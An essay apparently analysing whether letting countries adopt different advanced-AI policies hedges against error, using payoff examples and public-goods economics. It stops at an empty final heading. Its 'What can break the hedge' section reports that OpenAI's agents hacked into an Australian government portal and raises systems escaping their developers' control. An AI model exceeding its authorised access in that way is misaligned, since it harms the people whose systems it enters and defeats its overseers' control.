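# Different AI policies in different countries as a hedge against being wrong

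## What it means to hedge by letting countries differ

Governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, how much good it will do, and how tightly the state should control the companies that build it. They could negotiate a single policy, or each country, bloc or state within a federation could follow its own view. A jurisdiction is any such body that can make and enforce its own AI rules, and its stance is its overall position on advanced AI. Jurisdictional pluralism means letting jurisdictions hold different stances instead of agreeing on one. People can defend it simply as self-government, but the more specific claim is that variety works as a hedge, a choice that limits the loss if one's main belief turns out to be wrong.

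Suppose one bloc of countries pauses the development of AI systems more capable than today's but keeps using existing ones, while companies in another bloc go on building more capable systems. If advanced AI proves very dangerous, the first bloc will have been right to stop. If it proves safe and useful, the second bloc will have new medicines and economic growth, and can sell or share the medicines. This mixed world therefore looks better protected against error than one where everyone pauses and nobody has the medicines, or one where everyone proceeds and nobody has stood back from the danger.

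When some countries pause AI development and others continue, whether the split is a hedge depends on which harms the pausing countries avoid. If a dangerous system built abroad would also kill people in those countries, the pause doesn't protect their citizens, who lose the benefits of AI in the meantime.

### Dividing a bet among worldviews

The idea of spreading one's bets across whole outlooks has a clear source in philanthropy. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the large American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined a worldview as a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour one kind of giving. Such beliefs involve a mix of uncertainty about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty itself.

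The essay's main example is chickens. A leading malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, by the estimate Karnofsky used, while campaigns against battery cages could spare more than 200 hens per dollar. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a person's should think the campaigns about 10,000 times as effective, while someone who thinks hens don't suffer in a morally relevant way should think the campaigns worthless, and cost estimates can't settle which of them is right.

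Karnofsky argued that a funder should not put everything into the best guess when the funder finds several worldviews highly plausible and money has strongly diminishing returns within each. Karnofsky's rough intuition was that ten times the money in one cause would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews and ten equal parcels of money. One parcel does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in any of the others. Putting all ten parcels into the best worldview yields 5 × 2 = 10 units, while giving one parcel to each yields 5 + 9 = 14. Spreading the money does more good even though the funder knows which worldview looks best. This no longer holds if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, and Karnofsky did not recommend spreading to anyone highly confident in a single cause.

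The essay's second argument concerns people whose values differ so deeply that no common scale can compare them. If they negotiated before knowing who would be rich, they might well agree that whoever ended up with far more resources than the rest should put some into what each of the others cares about, up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would give up perhaps half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and the others would gain enormously.

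The AI debate has worldviews in this sense. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, described two camps and is sceptical of both. One fears systems beyond human control and wants global action to slow development, while the other sees a national race and wants development to speed up. These worldviews combine beliefs about facts, such as how likely disaster is, with value judgements, such as how important faster cures or national power are. Reasonable people who know the arguments can be found in both camps.

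However, a budget can be divided in a way that this choice cannot, because a dollar for hens does not undo a dollar for malaria nets. A government cannot pause for 60% of its citizens and proceed for the rest, because a company either trains the more capable model or does not, and once the model exists everybody lives with it. Governments can compromise by proceeding slowly or under conditions, but a compromise is still one policy, and if it is wrong, it is wrong for the whole country. Having different countries take different stances seems to avoid this problem, because each country makes an undivided choice and the division is between countries.

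The analogy with the funder is weaker than it first appears. Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, so it cared only about the expected amount of good and accepted a large chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky pointed out that investors diversify for fear of bankruptcy and that philanthropists have nothing comparable to fear. The funder therefore spreads its money because of diminishing returns, and any reduction in risk is a by-product. People who want countries to differ as a hedge have the investor's motive, because some outcomes of AI development would be comparable to bankruptcy. That may be a better reason than the funder's, but it needs its own defence because Karnofsky's argument doesn't support it. Pausing also may not have diminishing returns, and the expected value of having only some countries pause depends on whether it does. If the danger comes from the most capable system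 anywhere, the first country to pause may gain almost nothing and the last a great deal.

A funder decides how much money goes to each worldview, but nobody decides how much weight each national stance gets. That depends on which countries have the chips and the companies. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) puts the combined share of the United States and China at over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Karnofsky's imagined bargain would oblige such powers to spend something on what other people care about, but jurisdictional pluralism does not.

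### The laboratory and its condition

The idea has an older root in American federalism. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote a dissent that is now better known than the ruling. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* quotes his argument that one advantage of a federation is that a bold state, if its voters agree, can "serve as a laboratory" for untried policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The Court has never overruled the case, but later decisions recognising broad powers to regulate have effectively superseded it.

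People who quote Brandeis on states as laboratories tend to forget his condition that the experiments be "without risk to the rest of the country." That condition makes an experiment acceptable to people who did not vote for it. Oklahoma's ice licensing law met it easily, because if licensing made ice expensive, mostly Oklahomans paid. AI rules vary in how well they meet it. If a state requires age checks for chatbots and the rule turns out to be bad, the harm falls mainly on its own residents and the companies serving them. But a state or country that lets a company train a model able to break into computer networks also puts people elsewhere at risk.

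Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, draws nearly the same line today. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" in a Washington debate and argued that they should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This uses Brandeis's condition to decide which level of government handles each subject. The condition is harder to apply between countries, because there is no federal government above them to handle the catastrophic risks.

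Brandeis was writing about experiments, which differ from hedges. A hedge can work even if nobody learns anything, because a country that stayed out of a disaster is better off whether or not it understands why. An experiment is useful only if people can see the results, compare them and change course. Karnofsky's essay keeps the two apart, listing lessons that carry over from one cause to another, and the ability to change direction later, as benefits separate from the main case for diversifying. Hedging and experimenting can also conflict. A hedger wants countries to keep their different policies until the danger has passed, while an experimenter wants the worse policy dropped as soon as the result is clear. Both need each policy's effects to stay inside the country that adopts it. If the effects spill over the border, the neighbours are neither protected nor a clean comparison.

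### Where governments stand in late 2026

None of the governments below has paused. Their stances run from proceeding under legal conditions to proceeding with few.

The European Union has the most developed conditions. Its AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of those rules began on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation signed in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act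 After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the stated reasons as late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The same regulation banned AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent, so the delay does not mean that Europe has abandoned its stance. It does mean that the strict end of the present range of policies is less strict in practice than on paper.

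The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements but has also imposed controls, so one country can evidently hold two worldviews at once without dividing anything between them. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Trump credited American leadership partly to a refusal of "overly burdensome regulation". The order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, and it authorises no compulsory licensing. Ten days later, according to the Internet Governance Project, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access until the government lifted the ban on 30 June. In September,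 six companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories have since agreed to appoint external auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

American states vary much more. They enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by an industry group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Connecticut added a broad one this year over that group's objections. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the federal government has opposed them in other ways. Fiefia's own bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate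 after a White House letter called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Congress is now considering a federal law on the largest developers, and a November outline of its redraft would let more protective state laws stand.

China combines rapid deployment with state control. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, the government issued rules in May 2026 for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, with a target of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027. The rules subject agents in fields such as healthcare to mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. The 2026 agenda of the State Council, China's cabinet, also includes faster work on a comprehensive AI law, according to MLex's *China State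 Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

Most other countries have no frontier developer or, like Britain with Google DeepMind, host one owned by a foreign company. Their stances concern access, use and testing. Nagar and Eaves trace the differences largely to belief: the United Arab Emirates spends heavily on chips because its leaders expect AI to industrialise the country, Britain set up its AI Security Institute out of concern about large-scale harm, and India stresses development. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, studied 327 policy documents from four international forums, including the African Union and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. They found the forums pursuing the same ten themes with different tools, and ASEAN working with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once. The documents record governments' promises more than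 their actions, and two of the forums, APEC and the G20, include both the United States and China. Still, the study is good evidence that governments can share aims while adopting different rules, but it is weaker evidence of a hedge. If a country with no frontier laboratory declared a pause, frontier development would continue as before unless its market were large enough to influence developers.

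The American and Chinese governments both support, in principle, countries taking different approaches to AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the American delegation to India's AI summit in February rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". In Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman upheld every country's right to a path "suited to its national conditions and practical needs". Neither government presented these differences as insurance against its own mistakes. China also wants to work out "globally-applicable rules" with the United States, its top diplomat said in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

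The existing variety of policies therefore hedges less than the opening example would. It offers some protection against having too many or too few rules on deepfakes, hiring software or medical devices. It doesn't hedge against the possibility that the people who want a pause are right, because no major power has adopted one. Proposals to pace AI development mostly call for joint action rather than for one country to stop alone.

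### What can break the hedge

Even a wider range of national policies might not protect anyone. The hedge weakens when developers escape a strict rule by moving their work, or its legal home, to a looser jurisdiction and serving the same customers from there. Racing between countries also weakens it by tying one country's policy to another's. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A shared catastrophe would defeat the hedge entirely, since a system that escapes its developers' control need not stay in the country that allowed it. Systems have already crossed borders this way on a small scale, when OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026,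 *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*).

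## How a split choice hedges, and how spillovers undo it

How much a pause protects the country that adopts it depends on how its choice combines with its neighbours' choices. Economists have worked this out in fields such as disease control and climate policy, and most of their findings carry over to AI.

### Three ways national choices combine

Some effects of an AI policy stay within the country that adopts it, and where they do, one country's mistake doesn't harm the others. For example, if a country lets AI systems grade school exams and they grade badly, only its own pupils suffer.

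Other effects add up across countries. Climate is the standard case, because it responds to the total of all countries' emissions. Countries would face quite different incentives if each one's climate depended only on its own emissions, according to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. But a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets only a small share of the benefit. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to change the outcome, as Anomaly (2009) points out in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of a book of that name. AI-assisted fraud could work this way. A country with strict rules on voice cloning would slightly reduce the world's supply of fake calls but would still receive them from other countries.

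Sometimes a single country can affect everyone. To illustrate this, the economist Jack Hirshleifer in 1983 imagined an island called Anarchia, where each owner builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so everyone's protection depends on that dyke. Economists call this a weakest-link good. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007), the book that Anomaly reviewed, has a chapter on such goods. Barrett's chapter in *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), from the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, gives examples including the eradication of a disease, which fails if one country still has it, and resistance to antibiotics, which can develop wherever doctors prescribe badly and then spread abroad. A pathogen that terrorists release in one country also threatens all the others.

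A worldwide pause would be a weakest-link good if one dangerous AI system could do damage everywhere, which is disputed. Nobody can free-ride on a weakest-link good. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks reproduces a two-player version in which each player gives up 1 to contribute and receives 2 only if both contribute. A player who leaves the work to the other gets nothing, so each has good reason to contribute if they trust the other to do the same. The world did eradicate smallpox, whose last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, but every country gained from being rid of it. A government that thinks advanced AI is safe doesn't see a worldwide pause as protection.

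Brooks also objects that nothing in the Anarchia story stops owners from building a dyke around their own land. If two owners split a square island down the middle, each has a coast two side-lengths long. An owner who doesn't trust the neighbour can add a third length along the boundary and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. That means building half as much again, and the two owners together build five lengths where four would have been enough, but the cautious owner's safety no longer depends on the lowest dyke. A pausing bloc might try something similar by hardening its computer networks or stockpiling vaccines. If those defences worked, a danger that could have reached everyone would stay where it started, though the bloc would have to pay for the extra protection.

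Benefits can spread differently from harms. An American charity funded the research behind two polio vaccines that doctors use around the world. Barrett calls this a best-shot good, because the most successful contributor determines how much everyone gets. Research in rich countries also raises output in poor ones, by about $22 billion a year according to a 1990s estimate that Barrett cites. But knowledge made for one country's needs doesn't always suit another's. In 2000, only a tenth of the world's health research money went to the diseases that make up 90% of the burden on the poorest people. A country that paused AI development might therefore get many of the benefits of other countries' AI, but probably not all.

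### Two blocs and two worldviews

An invented example, with round numbers that are not estimates, shows what these patterns do to a split. The world consists of two equal blocs, and a bloc that proceeds gains 5 units. People with a cautious worldview believe that proceeding brings a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would do 100 units of harm worldwide, 50 to each bloc. People with a permissive worldview believe there is no such chance. The gains count even if a catastrophe follows. If neither bloc proceeds, the result is 0 on both views.

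Each cell below gives the expected result for the whole world, first on the cautious view and then on the permissive one.

| | Both pause | One pauses, one proceeds | Both proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stays at home | 0 / 0 | −5 / +5 | −10 / +10 |
| Harm is global, with a shared cause | 0 / 0 | −15 / +5 | −10 / +10 |
| Harm is global, with independent accidents | 0 / 0 | −15 / +5 | −26 / +10 |

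If harm stays within the bloc that proceeds, that bloc puts only its own 50 at risk. On the cautious view, it faces an expected loss of 10 against a gain of 5, so each bloc that proceeds makes the world 5 worse off. On the permissive view, each makes the world 5 better off. A split therefore falls 5 short of the best available result whichever view is right, while a single worldwide policy is either exactly right or 10 short. The split hedges by accepting a certain shortfall of 5 to avoid the risk of a shortfall of 10.

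Suppose instead that harm adds up across borders, and that the two blocs share the loss of 50 from each accident equally. The world totals stay the same, so a split choice still hedges for the world as a whole. But on the cautious view, the pausing bloc now loses 5 while the proceeding bloc breaks even. Half the harm falls on people who chose not to run the risk, which Brandeis's condition for state experiments was meant to prevent.

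The results change much more if one proceeding bloc can bring catastrophe to both. Suppose first that the danger has a single cause that is present or absent wherever AI is built. For example, any system above a certain level of capability, trained by the methods everyone uses, might escape control. On the cautious view, one proceeding bloc then brings the full expected loss of 20 and gains only 5, for a result of −15. If both proceed, the expected loss is still 20 but the gains double to 10, for a result of −10. The split is worse than both blocs proceeding whether or not a catastrophe happens. Without one, the world ends up with 5 instead of 10, and with one, it ends up with −95 instead of −90. Someone who fears disaster has good reason to want both blocs to pause, but no reason to prefer the split to both proceeding.

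If accidents are independent, each bloc has its own 20% chance of making a fatal error. If both proceed, the chance that neither makes one is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which leaves a 36% chance of catastrophe. A second catastrophe adds no further damage, so the expected loss is 36. With gains of 10, the expected result is −26. Here one bloc's pause does some good on the cautious view, raising the expected result from −26 to −15, though a worldwide pause would still be far better.

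Whether a worried country should pause alone also depends on whether the causes of catastrophe are shared or independent. Suppose the people of one bloc hold the cautious view and the other bloc will proceed whatever they do. If they pause, their expected loss is 10, from a 20% chance of losing 50. With a shared cause, proceeding as well would gain them 5 and add no danger, so their expected result would improve to −5. With independent accidents, proceeding would raise the chance of catastrophe to 36% and worsen their expected result to −13. Pausing alone benefits the bloc if its own AI work would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points, and benefits the world as a whole if the increase is more than 5 points. Between 5 and 10 points, the world would gain from the pause but the bloc would lose.

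This assumes that the other bloc's behaviour is fixed, although a pause might make a rival slow down or speed up. It also treats shared and independent causes as alternatives, when real dangers probably mix them. Companies in different countries share some sources of failure because they use similar training methods, but they differ in how carefully they test and guard their systems.

### When the benefits cross the border

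The figures so far assume that the pausing bloc gets none of the gains, which is too pessimistic if it can buy the medicines that AI helps to invent. If 60% of the gains reach it, it receives 3 of the 5 units. A bloc can't get more than 5, since a cure that both blocs discover still cures people only once. With global harm, the split then improves from −15 / +5 to −12 / +8. If all the gains reach the pausing bloc, the split gives −10 / +10.

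If accidents have a shared cause, the danger and the benefits are the same as when both countries proceed, so the pause changes who builds the systems but doesn't make anyone safer. If accidents are independent, the split is now better than both proceeding, because the world gets the same gains with a 20% chance of catastrophe instead of 36%. This is an argument for having only one developer, and it doesn't depend on hedging between worldviews.

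A split does best when the benefits cross the border and the harms stay at home. If no harm crosses and 60% of the gains do, the split gives −2 on the cautious view and +8 on the permissive view. If all the gains cross, it gives 0 / +10. On the cautious view the world then does as well as if both blocs had paused, and on the permissive view it does as well as if both had proceeded. The appealing picture of one bloc standing back while the other produces new medicines assumes this kind of case.

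Even then, the blocs may not settle into the split by themselves. If both believe that proceeding is worth the risk, each would rather let the other take the risk and still receive the benefits. Barrett describes situations in which some countries want to do the opposite of what others do as chicken games, after the contest in which each driver wants the other to swerve. In a chicken game over AI, two blocs could end up in the split that suits them both, or each could wait for the other to proceed.

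### Reasons to prefer a split

Hedging does not in itself add expected value. Suppose harms and gains both stay at home, and let *c* be the probability that somebody assigns to the cautious worldview. Each bloc that proceeds is then worth 5 − 10*c*. Two proceeding blocs are worth twice that and none is worth 0, so the split is always worth the average of the two uniform policies and can never beat the better one. If *c* is a half, all three are worth 0. Somebody who leans towards one worldview does best, on average, by wanting both blocs to follow it.

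When the harm is global, the split does worse. At even credence it is worth −5, while both countries pausing is worth 0. Both proceeding is worth 0 if accidents share a cause and −8 if they are independent. The hedge therefore needs another reason behind it, and people might offer four justifications.

Investors diversify because they dislike risk, but that reason supports a split less often than one might expect. When the two views are equally likely and harm is local, both pausing has the same expected value as the split and no uncertainty, so a risk-averse world would pause everywhere. The split becomes attractive when proceeding looks somewhat better than break-even. Suppose the cautious view has a probability of 40%, so that the chance of a catastrophe is 8%, and that a catastrophe would strike every bloc that proceeded. Both proceeding is then worth 2 on average, with an 8% chance of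 ending at −90. The split is worth 1 on average, with the same chance of ending at −45. It is the same bet at half the stake, and a cautious investor might well take it. With global harm and a shared cause, the split is worse than both proceeding in every outcome, so risk aversion gives no reason to prefer it.

Somebody might also refuse to trade the worldviews off against each other, since the calculation with *c* puts both on one scale, and there may be no such scale where they differ about values. One could then measure how far each policy falls short of what each worldview would have chosen, and pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. With local harm, this rule favors the split, whose largest shortfall is 5, compared with 10 for either uniform policy. With global harm and a shared cause, it favors either uniform policy, at 10, over the split, at 15. With independent accidents,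 it favors both countries pausing, at 10, compared with 15 for the split and 26 for both proceeding.

Karnofsky's reason for spreading a philanthropic budget was diminishing returns. The basic example has none, because the second bloc to proceed adds as much as the first. They appear once gains cross the border, because the second bloc already receives most of what it would have gained by proceeding. If the two views are equally likely and harm stays local, a split in which 60% of the gains cross is worth 3, while each uniform policy is worth 0. A split can also be the best policy when harm is global, if accidents are independent. With 60% of the gains shared, having one bloc proceed is the best of the three policies for anyone who gives the cautious view a probability between 12.5% and 40%. Below that range, the extra gains from a second developer outweigh the extra danger, and above it,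 the danger from even one developer outweighs the gains.

Learning is the remaining reason, and it helps only if the evidence arrives before the damage does.

### Differences of taste and differences of belief

The usual economic argument for local choice does not depend on these reasons. Oates's decentralization theorem, published in 1972, applies to a public service whose effects stay within each jurisdiction and which a central government could not supply more cheaply. For such a service, giving each jurisdiction the amount that is efficient for its own residents produces at least as much welfare as any uniform amount, and typically more, because a uniform amount would be too high for some places and too low for others.

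The two blocs satisfy the theorem if any harm stays within the bloc that causes it and each bloc's residents judge the result by their own worldview. If cautious people live in the pausing bloc and permissive people in the other, each group gets the policy it wants. The cautious group then values the result at 0 and the permissive group at 5, for a total of 5. A worldwide pause would total 0, because the permissive group would lose its 5. If both blocs proceeded, the total would also be 0, because the permissive group would value the result at 5 and the cautious group at −5.

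A split choice loses its advantage when harm is global. The cautious bloc expects to lose 10 from its neighbour's work, the permissive bloc still expects 5, and the total is −5. Under a shared cause, each uniform policy still totals 0. Oates's theorem excludes effects on other jurisdictions for this reason. When such effects exist, economists weigh the loss from making everyone follow one rule against the loss from leaving the spillovers uncorrected.

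Even when nothing crosses the border, the theorem has a deeper problem, because it judges how well people have done by whether they get what they want. That is reasonable for parks or school hours, where a town that wants more of something is not making a mistake. But much of the disagreement about AI is over facts. If the permissive bloc is wrong about the danger, its 5 was never a benefit, and its citizens would not call it one afterwards. The theorem is therefore a good argument for letting countries differ over how much privacy to give up for convenience, or over whether a machine should ever sentence a criminal. It is a weaker argument for letting them differ over whether a system will stay under control, where the hedge depends on the reasons given earlier.

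Oates also wrote about environmental policy in federations, where national governments often set standards and leave states or provinces to carry them out. Oates argued that decentralization means little unless the states or provinces also decide how strict the standards are. Likewise, a country with its own AI regulator adds nothing to the world's variety of policies if that regulator only administers safety rules written elsewhere.

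### The free driver

Climate negotiators worry about free riders, who benefit from other countries' emission cuts without making any. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) describes nearly the opposite problem. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet quickly and, on the rough estimate Weitzman used, for around $8 billion a year. A country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone if nobody stopped it. Everyone would get the cooling, along with side effects that might include ozone damage and changes in regional weather. A country that feared drought or flooding might go ahead over others' objections, and Weitzman called the country most eager to do so the dominant free driver.

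Particles released into the sky to cool the planet differ from a public good like clean air because people disagree about whether they want more of them. Weitzman coined the word "gob" for something that is good for some people and bad for others. The word fits advanced AI better than "shared good" or "shared danger" does. Anomaly made a related complaint about Barrett's book, which treated bans on human cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods even though many people had no settled opinion on these technologies or might welcome them. A worldwide pause on AI can look like a public good to people who fear AI and a worldwide loss to people who don't.

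In Weitzman's model, each nation has a preferred level of the gob and suffers a loss in proportion to how far the actual level is above or below it. A unit of excess causes a larger loss than a unit of shortfall, because overdoing a risky intervention seems worse than underdoing it. If nations act alone and can't undo what others have done, the actual level is the highest that any of them wants, so only the nation that wants the most is satisfied.

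Suppose five equal nations want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units. Each unit of excess causes a nation a loss of 0.75, and each unit of shortfall a loss of 0.25, a three-to-one ratio that Weitzman proposed for illustration. Without an agreement, the keenest nation sets the level at 10 units for everyone, and the combined loss is 25.5. The best level for the group is 1 unit, with a combined loss of 3.75. A complete ban, with a loss of 4, would also be far better than 10 units. Weitzman noted, though, that a ban can be worse than the keenest nation's choice when most nations want a large amount.

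Weitzman also proved that a voting rule could reach the best level. If excess does three times as much harm as shortfall, an increase would need three quarters of the votes and a decrease one quarter. In the five-nation example, four nations would vote to go from 0 to 1 but only three to go from 1 to 2, so the level would stop at 1. The proof requires every nation to have the same ratio of losses. Weitzman offered the scheme as a starting point for discussion and called it almost surely naïve, because countries have rarely let an international vote bind them. For AI, that ratio would be hard to agree on, because those who fear catastrophe and those who fear missing a cure for cancer disagree about which error is worse.

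The model partly applies to AI. A frontier system is expensive to build, but a bloc that expects to profit from one needs nobody else's money or consent. If any country's system could endanger everyone, the keenest developer would decide how much danger the world faces. Even if nine out of ten blocs paused, the chance of catastrophe under a shared cause would still be 20%. (The unilateralist's curse is a related problem, in which the actor who most overestimates an action's value goes ahead with it.) But Weitzman assumed that one country could not easily undo the effects of particles another had released. Good defences against harmful AI would make that assumption less accurate for AI and so reduce the free driver's power over other countries.

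### A hedge for whom?

An investor who divides money between shares and bonds owns both, but each person in a divided world lives in only one bloc. If AI turns out to be safe, people in the pausing bloc lose its benefits, however well the other bloc does. People in the proceeding bloc face all of that bloc's danger. The figures for a split describe the world as a whole, not the outcome for any one resident.

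Part of the reply is that some losses matter beyond the people who suffer them. Someone who most fears the end of civilisation would care a great deal that half the world survived, even if they lived in the other half. This argument works only if the disaster cannot reach the surviving half, and it will not persuade someone whose main concern is their own children.

Blocs can also bring each person's portfolio closer to the world's by sharing gains and losses. The proceeding bloc could sell its medicines cheaply to the pausing bloc, and the pausing bloc could promise help and refuge if the proceeding bloc's systems caused a disaster. The more they shared, the less it would matter where a person lived. In the example with local harm, a resident of the pausing bloc gets nothing from AI if the gains stay abroad and a full share if they all cross the border. But a proceeding bloc that regards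 AI as a source of national power has a reason not to share. Residents who dislike their bloc's stance could also move, though in practice mostly people with money or skills that other countries want can do so.

Another objection is that nobody chooses how much of the world adopts each policy, so the mix may not match how plausible each worldview is. A careful planner who thought the cautious worldview 30% likely might want about 30% of the world to pause. But if there were ten blocs, each with the same gain and local risk as before, and only one paused, the world would fall 45 short of the best result if the cautious view is right and only 5 short if the permissive view is right. That split gives some protection, but mostly against the less worrying mistake of pausing needlessly. Governments also listen to many of the same experts and companies, so they may well make the same mistake.

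Defenders of pluralism can answer that a planned split would need some central body to assign stances to countries. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett makes a similar point about world government. He argues that peoples and governments have very different preferences, that there is no ideal way to combine them, and that any central authority would end up favouring some over others. A single mistake by a body that assigned stances could also decide everything, which is what the hedge was supposed to prevent. Even a badly weighted accidental mixture may be safer than a uniform policy that such a body had got wrong.

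A split choice is a good hedge when harm stays within the bloc that causes it, because each bloc that pauses removes its own share of the danger, whatever its reasons. It fails when one bloc that proceeds can harm everyone, because the danger then depends on the boldest bloc, however many others pause.

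## What countries can learn from each other's AI policies

Differences between countries' AI policies are worth more if countries can learn from them. If each bloc's policy can harm only that bloc and neither ever changes course, a split can't beat the better of the two uniform policies, but it can if the blocs watch each other and switch. In the earlier example, suppose people give the cautious worldview a 60% chance of being right, so a bloc that proceeds expects to lose 1 unit. Suppose also that watching one bloc proceed for a few years would settle which worldview is right, and that both blocs would then choose again for another period of the same length.

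If both blocs pause throughout, they get 0 and learn nothing. If both proceed at first, they expect to lose 2, but there is a 40% chance that proceeding is safe and earns them 10 in the second period, so the plan is worth 2 overall. If only one proceeds at first, both still learn whether proceeding is safe and the expected loss is only 1, so the plan is worth 3. The blocs learn as much from one trial as from two, with half as many people at risk. But one bloc has to be willing to go first, and its trial has to settle whether proceeding is safe.

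### Waiting for the neighbour's results

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models the willingness to try a policy first, using two districts that can represent states in a federation or independent countries. Each district can run a trial of a new policy. The trial costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a success is worth 1. A district with no neighbour runs the trial if *p* is greater than *k*. For example, if *p* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.3, it gains 0.2 on average.

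A district whose trial fails can copy a neighbour's success. Suppose two districts are identical and one is already running a trial. A second trial helps the district that runs it only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or 25%. That is worth 0.25, less than the cost of 0.3, so the second district waits. But in that case the neighbour would copy the success and gain just as much, so the second trial is worth 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.5, to the two districts together, which is more than it costs.

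If only one district runs a trial, it ends up with 0.2 and the other gets 0.5 without running one. If both run trials, each ends up with 0.45. The second trial raises their combined total from 0.7 to 0.9, but the district that would have waited loses 0.05 by joining in. Each district would rather be the one that waits, so this is another chicken game. Similarly, a government that sets up an office to license AI for hospitals funds the office and suffers the harm from its mistakes, while every other health ministry can read the results.

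### Policies the neighbours won't want to copy

Callander and Harstad also asked which policies the districts would try. They placed policies on a line, which for AI could run from light regulation to strict. Each district has an ideal point on the line and is worse off the further a policy lies from it. The districts do best jointly when each tries a policy slightly closer to its neighbour's ideal point than it would choose for itself, so that the neighbour can use the result.

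Districts that act alone don't move their trials towards each other, and if their tastes are similar they move them apart. Each accepts a policy it likes less, because a neighbour that could comfortably copy the result would stop running trials of its own. Suppose the chance and cost are the same as before, and the cost of distance is the distance squared. If the ideal points are 0.4 apart, each district should move 0.1 towards the other, but instead each moves 0.05 away. If the ideal points are only 0.2 apart, each moves 0.4 away, so the districts try policies a full unit apart. The districts do best when their ideal points are about 0.45 apart, far enough that neither is tempted to wait for the other's result and close enough that each can still use the other's success.

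Callander and Harstad theorised that governments may choose worse policies to make other governments do their own research, but they did not test this, and it is hard to imagine a minister doing it. A milder version is plausible. Governments write AI rules around their own institutions, and a Chinese filing requirement may be of little use to a country without China's administrative machinery. Large differences between national policies are therefore not in themselves evidence that governments are running useful experiments.

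Callander and Harstad proposed letting two districts experiment first and then imposing a single policy on both. In their model, the median voter picks the policy and prefers one that has succeeded. Imposing a single policy after the trials is inefficient if both succeed, because one district has to give up a policy that suits it. But a district that expects a single policy has more reason to run a trial, because otherwise it may have to adopt its neighbour's policy. It also has a reason to try a moderate policy that the median voter might choose.

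Later harmonization can help only if a trial is more likely to fail than to succeed, so it would make things worse in the example with a 50% chance of success. In the paper's example, a trial has a one-in-three chance of success and costs 0.25, and later harmonization helps only if the ideal points are less than 0.35 apart. The condition tightens with more districts, because harmonization never helps if the chance of success is at least one divided by the number of districts. For the 27 members of the European Union, that threshold is a little under 4%. The case for harmonization is stronger if a common rule is valuable in itself, as companies that sell in many markets often argue.

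Callander and Harstad found another solution that needs no central authority. If a district that copies a successful policy pays the district that discovered it, a large enough payment can produce the best joint outcome. This seems more realistic between countries than harmonization, which needs somebody with the power to impose the final policy. Governments could share the cost of an expensive trial in one country in return for the data.

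### Whether a central government would try more

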